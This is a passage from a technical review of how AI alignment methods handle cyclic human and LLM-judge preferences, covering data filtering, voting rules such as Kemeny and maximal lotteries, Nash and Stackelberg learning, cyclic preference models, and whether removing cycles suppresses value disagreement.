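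The 1.3-point lead over win rates is only about twice its standard error, because each method had just five runs and scores varied by about a point between runs. HodgeRank, which fits scores to all the verdicts without deleting any, reached 52.5. If every pair has a winner, HodgeRank and win rates give the same rewards after the trainer rescales them. Their results still differed by 0.9 points, so a gap of that size can come from ties or chance. TCR also gives the same rewards as win rates when a set of responses has no cycles or ties, and with the main prompt, the judge produced a cycle in only 6.7% of sets of four responses.

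### Cleaning data for judges and reward models

*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cleans the data used to train a judge. A large model, Qwen2.5-Max, compared responses from 14 language models, with each pair shown in both orders. ELSPR treats a pair as tied if the verdict changes with the order. It finds each cluster of responses linked by preference cycles and ranks the responses in the cluster by how many comparisons they won. It then keeps only the original verdicts that agree with the new ranking, which removes about 20% of the data.

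Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a small judge on the remaining data. When this judge compared responses, an average of 50.5% fell into non-transitive clusters, versus 64.3% for a judge trained on all the data. Removing a random 20% of the data made almost no difference, so the reduction depended on which verdicts they removed.

The judge became more consistent, but its agreement with people improved much less, from 66.5% to 67.1%, or about four questions out of 650. Qwen2.5-Max itself had more non-transitive clusters (68.0%) than either small judge but agreed with people more often (68.9%).

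Some of the gain in consistency may come from reducing position bias. When a verdict changes with the order of the options, the two verdicts contradict each other, so the filter can keep at most one of them. The measure of non-transitivity also counts a tie as a preference in both directions. A judge whose verdicts change less often with the order will therefore score better on this measure, even if it has just as many true cycles.

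*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) filtered 40 million pairs of responses from public datasets. In the first stage, people checked a small share of the labels using search engines and language models, and their labels guided LLM judges on other pairs. In the second, two reward models screened the rest automatically. One of them, the "gold" model, was trained only on labels that people had verified. The filter kept a pair if its label agreed with the gold model and with either the other reward model or the LLM judges. Every label it kept therefore matches the gold model's scores, which can't form a cycle, so the filter removes at least one pair from any cycle in the data.

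The final data contained 26 million pairs. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on them averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, which was almost nine times larger, averaged 73.8. Adding some of the discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the smaller model's average to 88.6.

These gains are much larger than those of the other methods, but human guidance explains most of them. After eight rounds of the first stage, a reward model trained on the unfiltered pairs scored 72.2. The score was 74.2 when the pairs were filtered by only a reward model and LLM judges, and 79.0 when humans guided the filtering.

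### Were the deleted cycles errors?

The three methods that cut cycles all assume that most cycles are noise. Hu and colleagues prove that GED is likely to recover the true ordering if one exists and each judge reverses any given comparison less than half the time. But under those conditions, adding judges would make the majority right on every pair that the true ordering ranks, so any cycle that remained among very many judges would have to include a pair with a margin close to zero. A cycle with wide margins in a large group, as in the running example, is therefore evidence that the assumption is false.

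Yu and colleagues attribute preference cycles to low-quality data. In their appendix, however, they accept that a judge weighing criteria such as rigour and vividness could have cyclic preferences, as a group of voters can. Their filter does not distinguish these cycles from those caused by low-quality data.

*Voting with the Graph* defends its assumption by saying that cycles usually indicate random error when a judge evaluates responses on a single dimension. But its main experiment prompted the judge to weigh five criteria, including factual accuracy, clarity and engagement. The paper acknowledges in its appendix that TCR may filter out valid preferences when real conflicts between criteria dominate. It suggests that using several judges, or looking for the same circular pattern across many prompts, might distinguish these conflicts from random error. The paper also reports simulations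 in which 85% of the deleted verdicts were errors, but the simulations assume a true ranking, so they can't show whether one exists.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes human preferences as often intransitive, partly because of subjective tasks and disagreements between groups of annotators, so it does not treat all cycles as noise. It uses a single score as an approximation, and acknowledges that some of the discarded pairs were useful and that its strict guidelines may miss minority preferences.

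Better benchmark scores are weak evidence that the deleted comparisons were mistakes. A benchmark usually has one correct label for each pair, or one judge who picks the winner, so a model can't raise its score by preserving a conflict. The score could rise whether the filter removed errors or the less popular side of a real disagreement.

The evidence is better for questions with right answers. Hu and colleagues tested answer selection on five benchmarks, four of which have such questions, covering programming, mathematics and factual research. An answer's correctness can't depend on which other answer it is compared with, so cycles there are probably mistakes, and deleting them improved the results on all four. The team estimates that about three-quarters of the pairs in the Skywork data are also objective.

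A lower rate of cycles doesn't prove better judgement. When *Voting with the Graph* compared prompts for the judge, the prompt with the lowest cycle rate (2.3%) was the least accurate (76.8%), and the most accurate prompt (85.7%) had the highest cycle rate. Cautious prompts led the judge to declare more ties, and the paper's definition of a cycle excludes ties.

The Skywork team tested its filter more directly by asking people about random samples of the filtered pairs. People agreed with 86% of the labels the filter had kept and 92% of its reversals. This is good evidence that most of the labels it reversed were originally wrong, at least in data made up largely of factual and coding questions. Running the same test on deleted cycles, with separate results for questions of fact and questions of value, would show how often deletion removes an error.

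### Which comparison to cut

Even if every cycle contained a mistake, a developer would still need a rule for finding it. In the running example, three rankings each reverse one majority, so the developer can't choose between them by counting reversals. The table compares them with B, A, C, the ranking a fitted reward model produces.

| Ranking | Majorities reversed | Total margin reversed | Disagreements per 100 annotators |
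|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C over A | 20 points | 120 |
| B, C, A | A over B | 30 points | 130 |
| C, A, B | B over C | 50 points | 150 |
| B, A, C | A over B, C over A | 50 points | 150 |

The last column counts how often an annotator's preference on a pair differs from the ranking. Kemeny's rule, which the mathematician John Kemeny proposed in 1959, picks the ranking with the fewest such disagreements. This is the same as reversing the smallest total margin, so it drops the preference for C over A and puts A first.

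The voting rule called ranked pairs removes cycles differently. It accepts the majorities one at a time, from the largest margin to the smallest, and skips any that would complete a cycle. Here it accepts B over C, then A over B, and skips C over A. When three options form a cycle and the margins differ, both rules drop the majority with the smallest margin, but they can give different results when there are more options. Ranked pairs resembles the method of the judge in the earlier legal example who ranked the rules, except that the order comes from the margins and not from a norm.

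Whether weighting by margin justifies the cut depends on what the votes represent. *Voting with the Graph* points out that if each vote is a noisy copy of one correct ranking, Kemeny's ranking is the one most likely to be correct. If the annotators want different things, that justification doesn't apply, and the rule still overrides the 60% who prefer C to A.

The result can also depend on the software. Finding the best set of cuts is very slow for large sets, so both GED and TCR use a fast approximation published in 1993. It places unbeaten responses first and winless ones last. If neither kind remains, it takes the response whose wins exceed its losses by the most. With margins as weights, that response is B, which wins by 50 points and loses by 30. The approximation then returns B, C, A, although A, B, C is closer to the votes. Small sets don't need the approximation, because a computer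 can check every possible ranking (only 40,320 for eight responses).

A judge that gives one verdict per pair provides no margins. In a cycle of three, each response has one win and one loss, so which comparison TCR cuts depends on how the program breaks ties. The rewards become 1, 0 and −1, whereas win rates would give all three responses the same reward. Training would then favour one response over the others for no reason in the data.

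Deleting a random verdict from a cycle is a problem even if a true ranking exists. Suppose each verdict is right 80% of the time. Most cycles of three then contain one wrong verdict and two right ones, and a random deletion removes a right one 60% of the time. ELSPR instead drops all three verdicts, treating the responses as tied because each has the same number of wins.

Verdicts on other responses can help to locate the mistake. Suppose a judge's verdicts fit the ranking A, B, C, D except that it prefers D to A. Only by deleting the verdict for D over A can a single deletion remove every cycle. Comparing every pair of four responses gives six verdicts, which can form 64 patterns, 40 of them containing a cycle. In 24 of those 40, only one verdict can be deleted to remove every cycle, while in the other 16, deleting any one of three verdicts works.

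In *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, the blogger niplav examined the same ambiguity in random sets of preferences by counting the complete rankings that tied as closest to each set. The closest rankings were those that required adding or removing the fewest preferences. The average number of closest rankings rose from 1.9 with two options to 9.4 with four and about 40 with six. The figure for six options comes from a random sample.

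Two options can't form a cycle, so the ambiguity with two options comes from pairs with no preference or with a preference in each direction. The program seems to overcount. Calculating by hand from niplav's definition gives an average of 1.5 nearest consistent rankings for two options and about 2.6 for three, compared with the reported 1.9 and 3.9. The average still rises, so there is often more than one nearest consistent ranking.

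### Keeping only the safe comparisons

A developer who doesn't want to guess can leave part of the ranking blank. Nishimura (2012), in *The transitive core*, proposes a rule for inferring what would make a person better off when their preferences are cyclic. It ranks x at least as high as y only if two conditions hold for every option z:

- If the person finds z at least as good as x, they also find z at least as good as y.
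- If the person finds y at least as good as z, they also find x at least as good as z.

When there are no ties, this rule removes exactly those preferences that belong to a cycle of three. In the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A, the rule can't rank A above B, because the person prefers C to A but not to B. The same reasoning applies to the other two pairs, so A, B and C stay unranked relative to each other. If all three beat a fourth option, D, the rule keeps only the three preferences over D, which rank D last.

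Nishimura shows that this is the only rule that satisfies six conditions, one of which is that relabelling the options must not affect the result. A cycle of just three options looks the same if A becomes B, B becomes C and C becomes A, so a rule that favoured any of them would have to rely on something other than the preferences. Nishimura also distinguishes leaving options unranked from calling them equally good, which would be a claim about their value.

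The transitive core is cautious, so it can discard more comparisons than is necessary to remove the cycles. In the earlier example with four responses, where only D over A conflicted with the ranking, it keeps just one of the six comparisons, B over C, while cutting as few as possible keeps five. The core also doesn't account for margins, so it would discard a 90% majority that belonged to a cycle along with a 51% one.

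A reward model trained without the comparisons among A, B and C still ranks the three responses, because it has to give each one a score and will base those scores on what it has learned from other prompts. To keep the three unranked, a developer would also have to prevent the model from generalizing in this way.

### Penalising cycles in a model's own choices

Another approach leaves the human data alone and trains the model to make consistent choices. *ContraSolver* (Zhang, Yin and Wan, 2024) has a language model resolve contradictions among its own preferences. Hu and colleagues included it as one of the comparison methods in their training experiment with Llama-2-7B, where it scored 66.7, about the same as picking the longest response.

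An explicit penalty would add a term to the training objective that grows as the model's choices become less transitive. If L(A, B) is the logarithm of the odds that the model picks A over B, one possible penalty is

(L(A, B) + L(B, C) + L(C, A))²

This is zero whenever the choices fit a Bradley–Terry model. For choices that match the shares in the running example, the sum inside the brackets is about 2.1. A gentler penalty could apply only to choices that no mixture of transitive rankings can produce, and would not penalize the running example.

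A penalty still replaces the cycle with a particular ranking. The squared version pushes all three log-odds down equally. If nothing else constrains them, each falls by about 0.7, which brings their sum to zero. The model then prefers B slightly to A, and both to C, which is the same ranking a fitted reward model produces. For an agent that makes many trades, avoiding money pumps may matter more than preserving the cycle.

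## Training methods that keep cycles

Most of the methods so far end with a single ranking, so they have to break any cycle. Others keep the pairwise preferences intact and train toward a different target, such as a set of probabilities over responses, or a first answer followed by a reply to it. A developer then doesn't need a ranking, but still needs a way to choose an answer when majorities conflict.

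### A lottery that no response beats

Suppose two players each name a response, and the first player's payoff is the majority margin of their response over the other player's. In the running example, naming A wins 30 points against B and loses 20 against C. The game is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. As in rock-paper-scissors, anyone who always names the same response will lose to an opponent who expects it. But John von Neumann's 1928 theorem on such games guarantees a way of choosing at random that never loses on average, whatever the opponent does.

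Those probabilities are a maximal lottery, a mix of options that no other option or mix beats by majority margin on average. Halpern and colleagues trace the idea to Germain Kreweras in the 1960s and credit Peter Fishburn with developing it. When three options form a cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. In the running example, the lottery gives A 50% (from B's margin over C), B 20% (from C's margin over A) and C 30% (from A's margin over B).

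| Opponent | The lottery's average margin, in points |
|---|---|
| A | 0.20 × (−30) + 0.30 × 20 = 0 |
| B | 0.50 × 30 + 0.30 × (−50) = 0 |
| C | 0.50 × (−20) + 0.20 × 50 = 0 |

No response beats the lottery. No mix beats it either, because its margin against a mix is an average of these three zeros.

The probabilities differ from the shares of annotators who rank each response first (40%, 35% and 25%). B gets the lowest probability, although a fitted reward model would rank it first. The mix includes B only to keep C from beating it, and B beats C by so much that a low probability is enough.

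An odd consequence is that an option's probability can rise because some people rank it lower. Suppose a quarter of the 40% group move B from second place to last. The margin of B over C falls from 50 points to 30, and the other margins stay the same. In the new lottery, B's probability rises to 25%, and A and C get 37.5% each.

In other ways, the lottery is better than a single score. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets all the probability. Exact duplicates don't change the outcome, so four copies of A would share its 50%. With a standard reward model, the same four copies would rank C first.

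### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, applies the same idea to a whole language model. The developer first trains a preference model, which estimates the chance that people prefer one response to another. The language model then generates responses that compete with those of an opponent, usually a version of itself, and training makes its winning responses more likely. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can improve its chances by changing how it responds. For one prompt with a fixed list of responses, this equilibrium is the maximal lottery.

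Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the original model, as in RLHF. The equilibrium probability of a response is then proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(w/τ). Here w is the response's chance of beating one drawn from the trained model, and τ is the strength of the penalty. If the three responses in the running example start out equally likely, the equilibrium is:

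| Penalty τ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.0% | 34.3% | 31.7% |
| 0.1 | 44% | 32% | 24% |
| Close to 0 | 50% | 20% | 30% |

A strong penalty keeps the opponent close to the original model, so each response is compared against roughly the original mix. Borda scoring works the same way, and the first row has the Borda order of B, A, C. A developer who chooses Nash learning to avoid Borda scoring can therefore end up close to it.

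*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that, without the penalty and when no pair is tied, Nash learning mixes responses exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. Nash learning can settle on a single response only if no other response beats it, and without ties, that response must beat all the others, which makes it a Condorcet winner.

A cycle therefore doesn't guarantee a mix of responses. In one of the paper's examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with between 51% and 53% of the vote, so Nash learning would always give the fourth. In another example, all four responses form a cycle, but the equilibrium gives three of them a probability of one third each and never uses the fourth.

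The paper presents this mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences. But if one response beats every other by 51% to 49%, the minority's preferences are not preserved at all. The paper's proof that such winners are rare applies only to small panels of labellers.

### The colour experiment

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* compares RLHF with a form of Nash learning on a simple task. The researchers prompted Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to choose a favourite colour from red, blue and green. They invented populations with known preferences and drew 2,048 comparisons from each.

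| Population | RLHF | Lottery method |
|---|---|---|
| Two people rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | Red, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| The same people, without green | Blue, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| Three people whose rankings form a Condorcet cycle | Green, always | About a third each |

In the first population, blue is the Condorcet winner but red has the highest Borda score. Removing green, which nobody ranks first, changes which colour RLHF selects. In the third population, all three colours have the same Borda score, so chance variation in training can give one a slightly higher reward, and further training then magnifies the difference. Green won in this run, although the preferences did not favour it over the other colours.

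The experiment confirms the theory in a case where the right answer is known, but a model with no preference among the colours would produce equal thirds without learning anything about the cycle. A population like the one in the running example, with a target of 50%, 20% and 30%, would better test whether training produces the right probabilities.

### Preference models that can store a cycle

Nash learning works only if the preference model can represent cycles. A model that processes both responses together can represent them, but it needs a separate run for every pair, and its output may depend on the order of the responses. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with the General Preference Model. It processes each response separately, as a reward model does, but assigns each one several numbers instead of a single score.

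In the simplest version, each response is a point on a circle with an angle θ. The log-odds that people prefer A to B are

sin(θ(A) − θ(B))

Three responses spaced 120 degrees apart on a circle form a cycle in which each beats the next about 70% of the time. Swapping two responses only changes the sign of their preference score, so the model can't have position bias. With enough circles, the model can represent any set of pairwise preferences.

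On four sets of cyclic preferences, this model predicted every comparison correctly, while a Bradley–Terry model got between 50% and 63% right. A large gap was inevitable, because a model that gives each item a single score can match at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle, or 67%.

These cycles were built from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses separately for honesty, helpfulness, truthfulness and instruction following, rather than from anyone's stated preferences. For example, A might be more honest than B, B more helpful than C, and C more honest than A, with each comparison treated as an overall preference. The cycle arises because the criterion changes from pair to pair, so the test shows that the model can store cycles but not that real preference data contain them.

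Results on ordinary benchmarks are harder to interpret. With a small base model, the General Preference Model scored 82.3% on RewardBench, a test of reward models, compared with 74.9% for Bradley–Terry. With a larger base model, the gap shrank to 1.3 points. The extra numbers the model assigns to each response could raise its score even if the test contained no cycles. A chatbot trained with the small preference model had a final win rate of 48.3% against GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 44.2% for one trained with Bradley–Terry rewards. But its answers were longer, and after a correction for length its win rate was lower, at 37.7% compared with 42.2%.

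*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* points out that the General Preference Model, when it uses a single circle, can't represent three responses that form a cycle and a fourth that beats all of them. The fourth can beat the others only if they all lie within the half-circle on one side of it. But points within a half-circle are ordered from one end to the other, so they can't form a cycle. More circles help, but for any fixed number of circles, there is some cycle that the model can't represent together with a response that beats all of its members.

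The paper's solution, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, adds an ordinary score to the cyclic part:

log-odds of A over B = r(A) − r(B) + cyclic part

The cyclic part has a maximum size, so a high enough score can always put the fourth response ahead. In tests with three responses in a cycle and one that beat them all, the hybrid found the best response faster than the General Preference Model and ended with higher accuracy. These cycles were also built from UltraFeedback ratings. On RewardBench 2, which is not made up of constructed cycles, the hybrid beat the best alternative by only 1.2 points with a small base model and 0.9 with a larger one.

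According to the paper, the cyclic part may also capture some of the transitive preferences, so its size may not accurately measure how much real conflict a dataset contains.

The training schedule also reduces the influence of the cyclic part, giving it no weight in the first round and only 42% of its normal weight by the third. It gives the ordinary score extra weight throughout. With the smaller preference model, this schedule raised the peak length-corrected win rate by 1.75 points over training with fixed weights. Some of that improvement may have come from learning less from the cyclic part.

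### Several criteria at once

If an LLM judge's preferences form a cycle because it weighs several criteria, asking it about each criterion separately might remove the cycle. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this with checklists in *Back to Blackwell* and found that splitting the judgement reduced cycles but did not eliminate them.

A developer could run Nash learning on a weighted average of the criteria, but would have to choose the weights. *Back to Blackwell* builds on an alternative, the Blackwell winner, named after the mathematician David Blackwell. The Blackwell winner is the mix of responses that does best on its worst criterion against its toughest opponent.

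Suppose response A is more accurate than response B in 80% of comparisons, and B is kinder than A in 80%. A model that always gives A will win only 20% of the time on kindness against an opponent that always gives B. Giving each response half the time raises the worst-case win rate on either criterion to 35%, the highest any mix can guarantee. With one criterion, there is always a mix that wins at least half the time against any opponent, counting ties as half a win, but with several criteria there may be no such mix.

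The order of play now matters. If the opponent committed to a mix first, the model could copy it and score 50% on both criteria. Ordinary Nash learning relies on the order making no difference, so its methods don't apply directly.

The paper's algorithm, PROSPER, gets round this by penalising the *opponent* for moving away from a fixed reference model. A formula then gives the opponent's best reply, so there is no need to train a second model. For each prompt, PROSPER takes four steps:

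1. It samples responses from the current model and the reference model.
2. A judge compares them on every checklist item.
3. The algorithm finds the item on which the current model does worst against the penalised opponent.
4. It makes responses that do well on that item more likely.

The researchers trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. On benchmarks of instruction following and general chat, PROSPER did better than every method they compared it with.

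PROSPER doesn't need weights, but concentrating on the worst item is still a decision about how to combine criteria. If the model is weakest on a minor formatting item, that item can decide what the model learns from the prompt. This gives whoever writes the checklist a lot of influence, because adding an item can change the training target even if few users care about that item.

### A first answer and a reply

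Pásztor and colleagues propose Stackelberg learning, which avoids random answers by having two players move in turn. A Leader gives a response, and a Follower sees it and tries to give one that people prefer. The Leader chooses its response taking into account that the Follower will try to beat it.

In the running example, A's worst result is a 60–40 loss to C, B's is a 65–35 loss to A, and C's is a 75–25 loss to B. The Leader therefore chooses A, whose worst loss is the narrowest. Voting theorists call this rule minimax. The Follower replies to A with C, to C with B, and to B with A, so applying the Follower repeatedly goes through the whole cycle.

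This suits a user who can ask for another answer. The 35% who rank A last would see A, then C, their second choice, and then B, their favourite. All three responses appear within three answers, while independent draws from the maximal lottery would take nearly seven on average.

Pásztor and colleagues tested language models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters. The Follower's responses consistently beat those of models trained with RLHF or Nash learning, while the Leader did about as well as the Nash-trained model. The Follower also improved answers from other models without further training. The Follower has an advantage, though, because its answer comes from two rounds of generation. In the running example, a user who reads only the Leader's answer always gets A, with no sign that a majority would prefer C.

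### What a lottery guarantees

The best theoretical argument for maximal lotteries is about average benefit and relies on the same assumptions as the earlier defence of Borda scoring. The parameter η measures how reliably annotators pick the response that benefits them more. An annotator comparing a response worth 1 with one worth 0 picks the better one with odds of e^η to 1.

According to Halpern and colleagues, the main result of *Distortion of AI Alignment* is that, for large η, a maximal lottery guarantees at least about 2/η of the highest possible average benefit. No rule can guarantee more if each annotator makes only one comparison. The Borda winner can guarantee at most about 1/η. At η = 10, that is roughly 20% for the lottery and no more than 10% for Borda. The lottery keeps its advantage when training includes the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, as long as the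 comparison is with models that stay equally close to the original.

These are worst cases, and a lottery can do worse than Borda in a particular population. Each user who asks once sees a single draw, so these are the chances of getting an answer they like in the running example:

| Method | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A (Stackelberg Leader) | 40% | 25% | 35% |
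| Always B (Borda) | 35% | 40% | 25% |
| Maximal lottery | 34.5% | 31% | 34.5% |

Always giving B produces slightly more first choices than the lottery and far fewer last choices. Over many requests, the lottery has the advantage that no group always gets its least preferred answer. That may matter little to someone who asks once about an estranged parent, and anyone who asks again may get contradictory advice. Pásztor and colleagues also point out that randomness is undesirable where people need consistent answers.

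A developer also can't expect to reproduce the lottery's exact probabilities from a small sample. If support for C over A fell from 60% to 50.1%, the lottery would give A about 62% and C about 37%. At 49.9%, A would become the Condorcet winner and get 100%. With only 25 annotators comparing A and C, the sample would show a majority for A about 15% of the time, even though 60% of the population prefers C.

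Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicates can also change the lottery, however similar they are. Suppose A has two versions that do equally well against B and C, but 51% of people prefer the first to the second. The first version then gets all of A's 50%. This is harmless if the versions differ only in wording, but it means the model will lose variety that people barely have an opinion about.

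### Have these methods avoided choosing a rule?

Supporters can fairly claim that these methods don't reverse a majority just to make the data fit a score. In further support of lotteries, *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* cites a 2020 theorem by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt showing that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that meets versions of Arrow's conditions.

But this escapes Arrow's original theorem only by giving up a transitive ranking of all the lotteries. The rule finds a lottery that no other lottery beats, and whether one lottery beats another depends only on the margins between the responses in them, which is a form of independence. However, always giving A, always giving B and always giving C are also lotteries, and they still beat one another in a cycle. The probabilities the rule chooses also depend on which responses are available. If the developer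 removes B from the running example, C's probability rises from 30% to 100%.

Each method also assumes a particular way of handling conflict. Maximal lotteries count every annotator equally, regardless of how much each one cares. They give a 49% minority nothing when there is a Condorcet winner, and they aren't designed to represent groups in proportion to their size. Stackelberg learning is designed to avoid heavy defeats, and PROSPER concentrates on the weakest criterion. People could reasonably reject any of these principles, so choosing a method still means choosing an aggregation rule.

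The General Preference Model and its hybrid successor are different because they can store a cycle without a rule for handling it. The developer needs to choose a rule only when using the stored preferences to train a language model, and could first derive a lottery, a minimax answer or a Borda winner from the same preference model and compare the results. With a fitted reward model, the developer no longer has that choice because fitting has already removed the cyclic part of the preferences.

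## Whether removing cycles suppresses disagreement over values

Removing a cycle could suppress disagreement over values in three ways, each of which requires different evidence to show. The developer could lose the record that people disagree, the trained model could offer a narrower range of answers, or the developer could make a moral choice as part of a technical step that nobody thinks to question.

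| Possible harm | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Losing the record of disagreement | Nobody can work out from the remaining data how many people held each view |
| Narrowing what the model says | A model trained without the cycles gives a smaller range of answers than one trained on the same data with them |
| Hiding a moral choice | Another reasonable way of breaking the cycles would have changed the result, but nobody recorded who chose this one or why |

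These harms can occur separately. A developer who archives every comparison has kept the record even if the model always gives the same answer. No one can tell from the model's answers whether the aggregation rule was chosen on purpose, because Borda scoring gives the same ranking whether a developer adopted it after a public debate or by accident.

### What the record has to contain

In the running example, the cycle helps preserve the record of disagreement. If every annotator has a transitive ranking, each must agree with exactly two of the three majorities, because the majority shares add up to 200%. The 35% who prefer B to A must therefore rank the responses B, C, A, and the same reasoning identifies the other two groups.

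Suppose the developer breaks the cycle by deleting the comparisons between C and A. Many other populations could produce the remaining shares, 65% for A over B and 75% for B over C. For instance, 65% of people might rank the responses A, B, C, while 10% rank them B, A, C and 25% rank them C, B, A. That population has no cycle, and 75% of its members prefer A to C.

A dataset can also keep a cycle but lose the record of how many people disagreed, if the developer stores only the majority's choice on each pair. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that such majority labels silence minority views by treating them as noise. It adds that the usual measures of agreement between annotators encourage this, since high scores require removing the annotators or labels that differ.

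Preference data leaves out some conflicts between values. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) models a person with several priorities that all carry authority, and finds that forcing such a person to choose between two options can distort the answer. Letting people say they are undecided can also considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn their preferences.

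Some lost disagreement is about things other than values, though. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Diverging Preferences* that most disagreements in the datasets they examined came from factors such as underspecified tasks and differing tastes in style. Standard reward models and LLM judges failed to account for these disagreements, but losing a preference for shorter answers matters less than losing a view about how to treat a parent.

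### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that RLHF narrows a model's answers. It uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which a trained model virtually disregards minority preferences.

If 51% of people prefer one response to another, a language model trained only to maximise an accurate reward will always give the first. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model prevents this, but it also carries over the original model's biases. At the penalty strength the theory assumes, the trained model's odds of giving the first response over the second equal the original model's odds multiplied by the annotators' odds of preferring it. If the original model chooses the first response 99 times out of 100 and 70% of annotators prefer the second, the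 trained model will still choose the first about 98% of the time.

Xiao and colleagues tested this on two small, older models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, using a public preference dataset with 112,000 training examples. For each test prompt, they generated two responses and measured the mismatch between how strongly the language model and the reward model favoured one over the other, with zero meaning perfect agreement. For Llama-2-7B, the mismatch was 2.23 with standard RLHF and 1.57 with their alternative, which encourages the model to spread its probability over more responses. With a penalty one-tenth as strong, the improvement was smaller, from 1.53 to 1.33. The largest improvement for OPT-1.3B was from 1.16 to 0.68.

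A model can have a large mismatch without having dropped a minority opinion. The probability of a text shrinks with every word, so a model can give one response a far lower probability than another just because it is longer. Xiao and colleagues suggest that length may be why the original models' leanings were so often close to 0% or 100%. In the setting where their alternative lowered Llama-2-7B's mismatch to 1.57, it also made the model's output less varied, reducing its entropy from 1.05 to 0.79.

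The study doesn't isolate the effect of removing cycles either. Its argument works with only two responses, which cannot form a cycle, and the collapse occurs even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. The cause is a later step, in which training maximises a score while keeping the model close to a reference model that already favours one response. Methods that keep cycles can collapse too. In the colour experiment, the lottery method almost always chose blue, although two of the five people ranked it last.

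Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, found a similar narrowing when they compared models' answers to survey questions with people's. They measured a distance that is zero when models and people choose each answer at the same rate. For American respondents, it rose from 0.37 before alignment to 0.53 after for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B. Only GPT-3 moved closer to people, on a personality questionnaire. But "alignment" here covers several kinds of training, so the results don't show which kind caused the change.

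A researcher could isolate the effect of removing cycles by training two models on copies of the same dataset, one with the cycles deleted and the other with an equal number of random comparisons deleted. If removing cycles suppresses disagreement over values, the first model should express fewer views than the second on questions that divide people. Neither of these studies ran this experiment.

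### Disagreement without cycles

Suppose 51% of people rank three responses A, B, C and 49% rank them C, B, A. A beats B and C, and B beats C, so there is no cycle to remove. Borda scoring, majority labels and Nash learning without a penalty all choose A, even though 49% of people rank it last and nobody ranks B last.

Even the complete pairwise shares do not show how divided these people are. The shares would be the same if 2% of people ranked the responses A, B, C and the other 98% were spread evenly over all six rankings. Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements*, use a similar pair of populations to show that pairwise comparisons can't distinguish two opposing camps from a wide scatter of views. They propose asking people for their favourite from a larger set. With all three responses on offer, B would get no votes from the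 two camps but about a third from the scattered population.

Conversely, disagreement can persist in a system without cycles. A developer could give each group in the running example its own reward model, weighted by the group's share of annotators. Each reward model is transitive, but together they reproduce the majorities of 65%, 75% and 60% exactly.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, developed a way to learn a collection of reward models without knowing which annotator belongs to which group. The goal is that, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of reward models that score one higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it. The number of reward models needed depends on how close the match must be, not on the number of annotators. In tests, the learned collections matched the annotators' disagreements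 better than the best possible single reward model.

The reward models in such a collection may not correspond to real groups. Many different collections fit the same shares, as the two populations above do. Chawla and colleagues also fitted several rankings to the answers of a single language model. A developer who wants to represent actual groups still needs to know who made each comparison.

### Three kinds of pluralistic alignment

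Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways a model can serve people with different values. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) sets out the evidence each would need.

| Kind | What the model does | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents the range of reasonable answers | It covers the views people hold and adds none that they don't |
| Steerable | Answers from a perspective the user specifies | Its answers move closer to independent evidence about that perspective |
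| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population does | Its frequencies match, and it does not drop rare answers |

A model without preference cycles can achieve Overton pluralism because a single response can describe several views, and a reward model can give that response the highest score. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses RLHF to train one small model to do this. The main obstacle may be annotators' preferences, since Sorensen and colleagues note that people tend to prefer assertive answers. A model can also create false balance by presenting a fringe view as an equal alternative.

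Steerable pluralism needs a ranking for each perspective. Each ranking can be transitive, except where the perspective is something like "what most people in this country prefer", which can contain a Condorcet cycle.

Distributional pluralism concerns how often a model gives each answer, and a set of frequencies cannot form a cycle. A single score could produce the right frequencies if training made each response's probability proportional to e^score, as Xiao and colleagues propose. But a score fitted to everyone's pooled comparisons may produce the wrong frequencies. In the running example, the model would answer A 35% of the time, B 38% and C 27%, whereas 40% of people rank A first, 35% rank B first and 25% rank C first. In the 51–49 example, the model would answer B about a third of the time, although B is nobody's first choice.

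Matching the overall population is not enough if the model is also supposed to represent groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, where 80% of one and 20% of the other choose a given answer. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still matches the overall average of 50%.

### Answers in proportion to first choices

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose population-proportional alignment, which makes the chance of each response reflect the share of people who like it best. Pairwise data don't always determine that share, but they set an upper limit on it. Anyone whose favourite is A prefers it to every rival, so A's share of first choices can't exceed the lowest share it gets in any pairwise comparison. The method makes each response's probability proportional to this limit.

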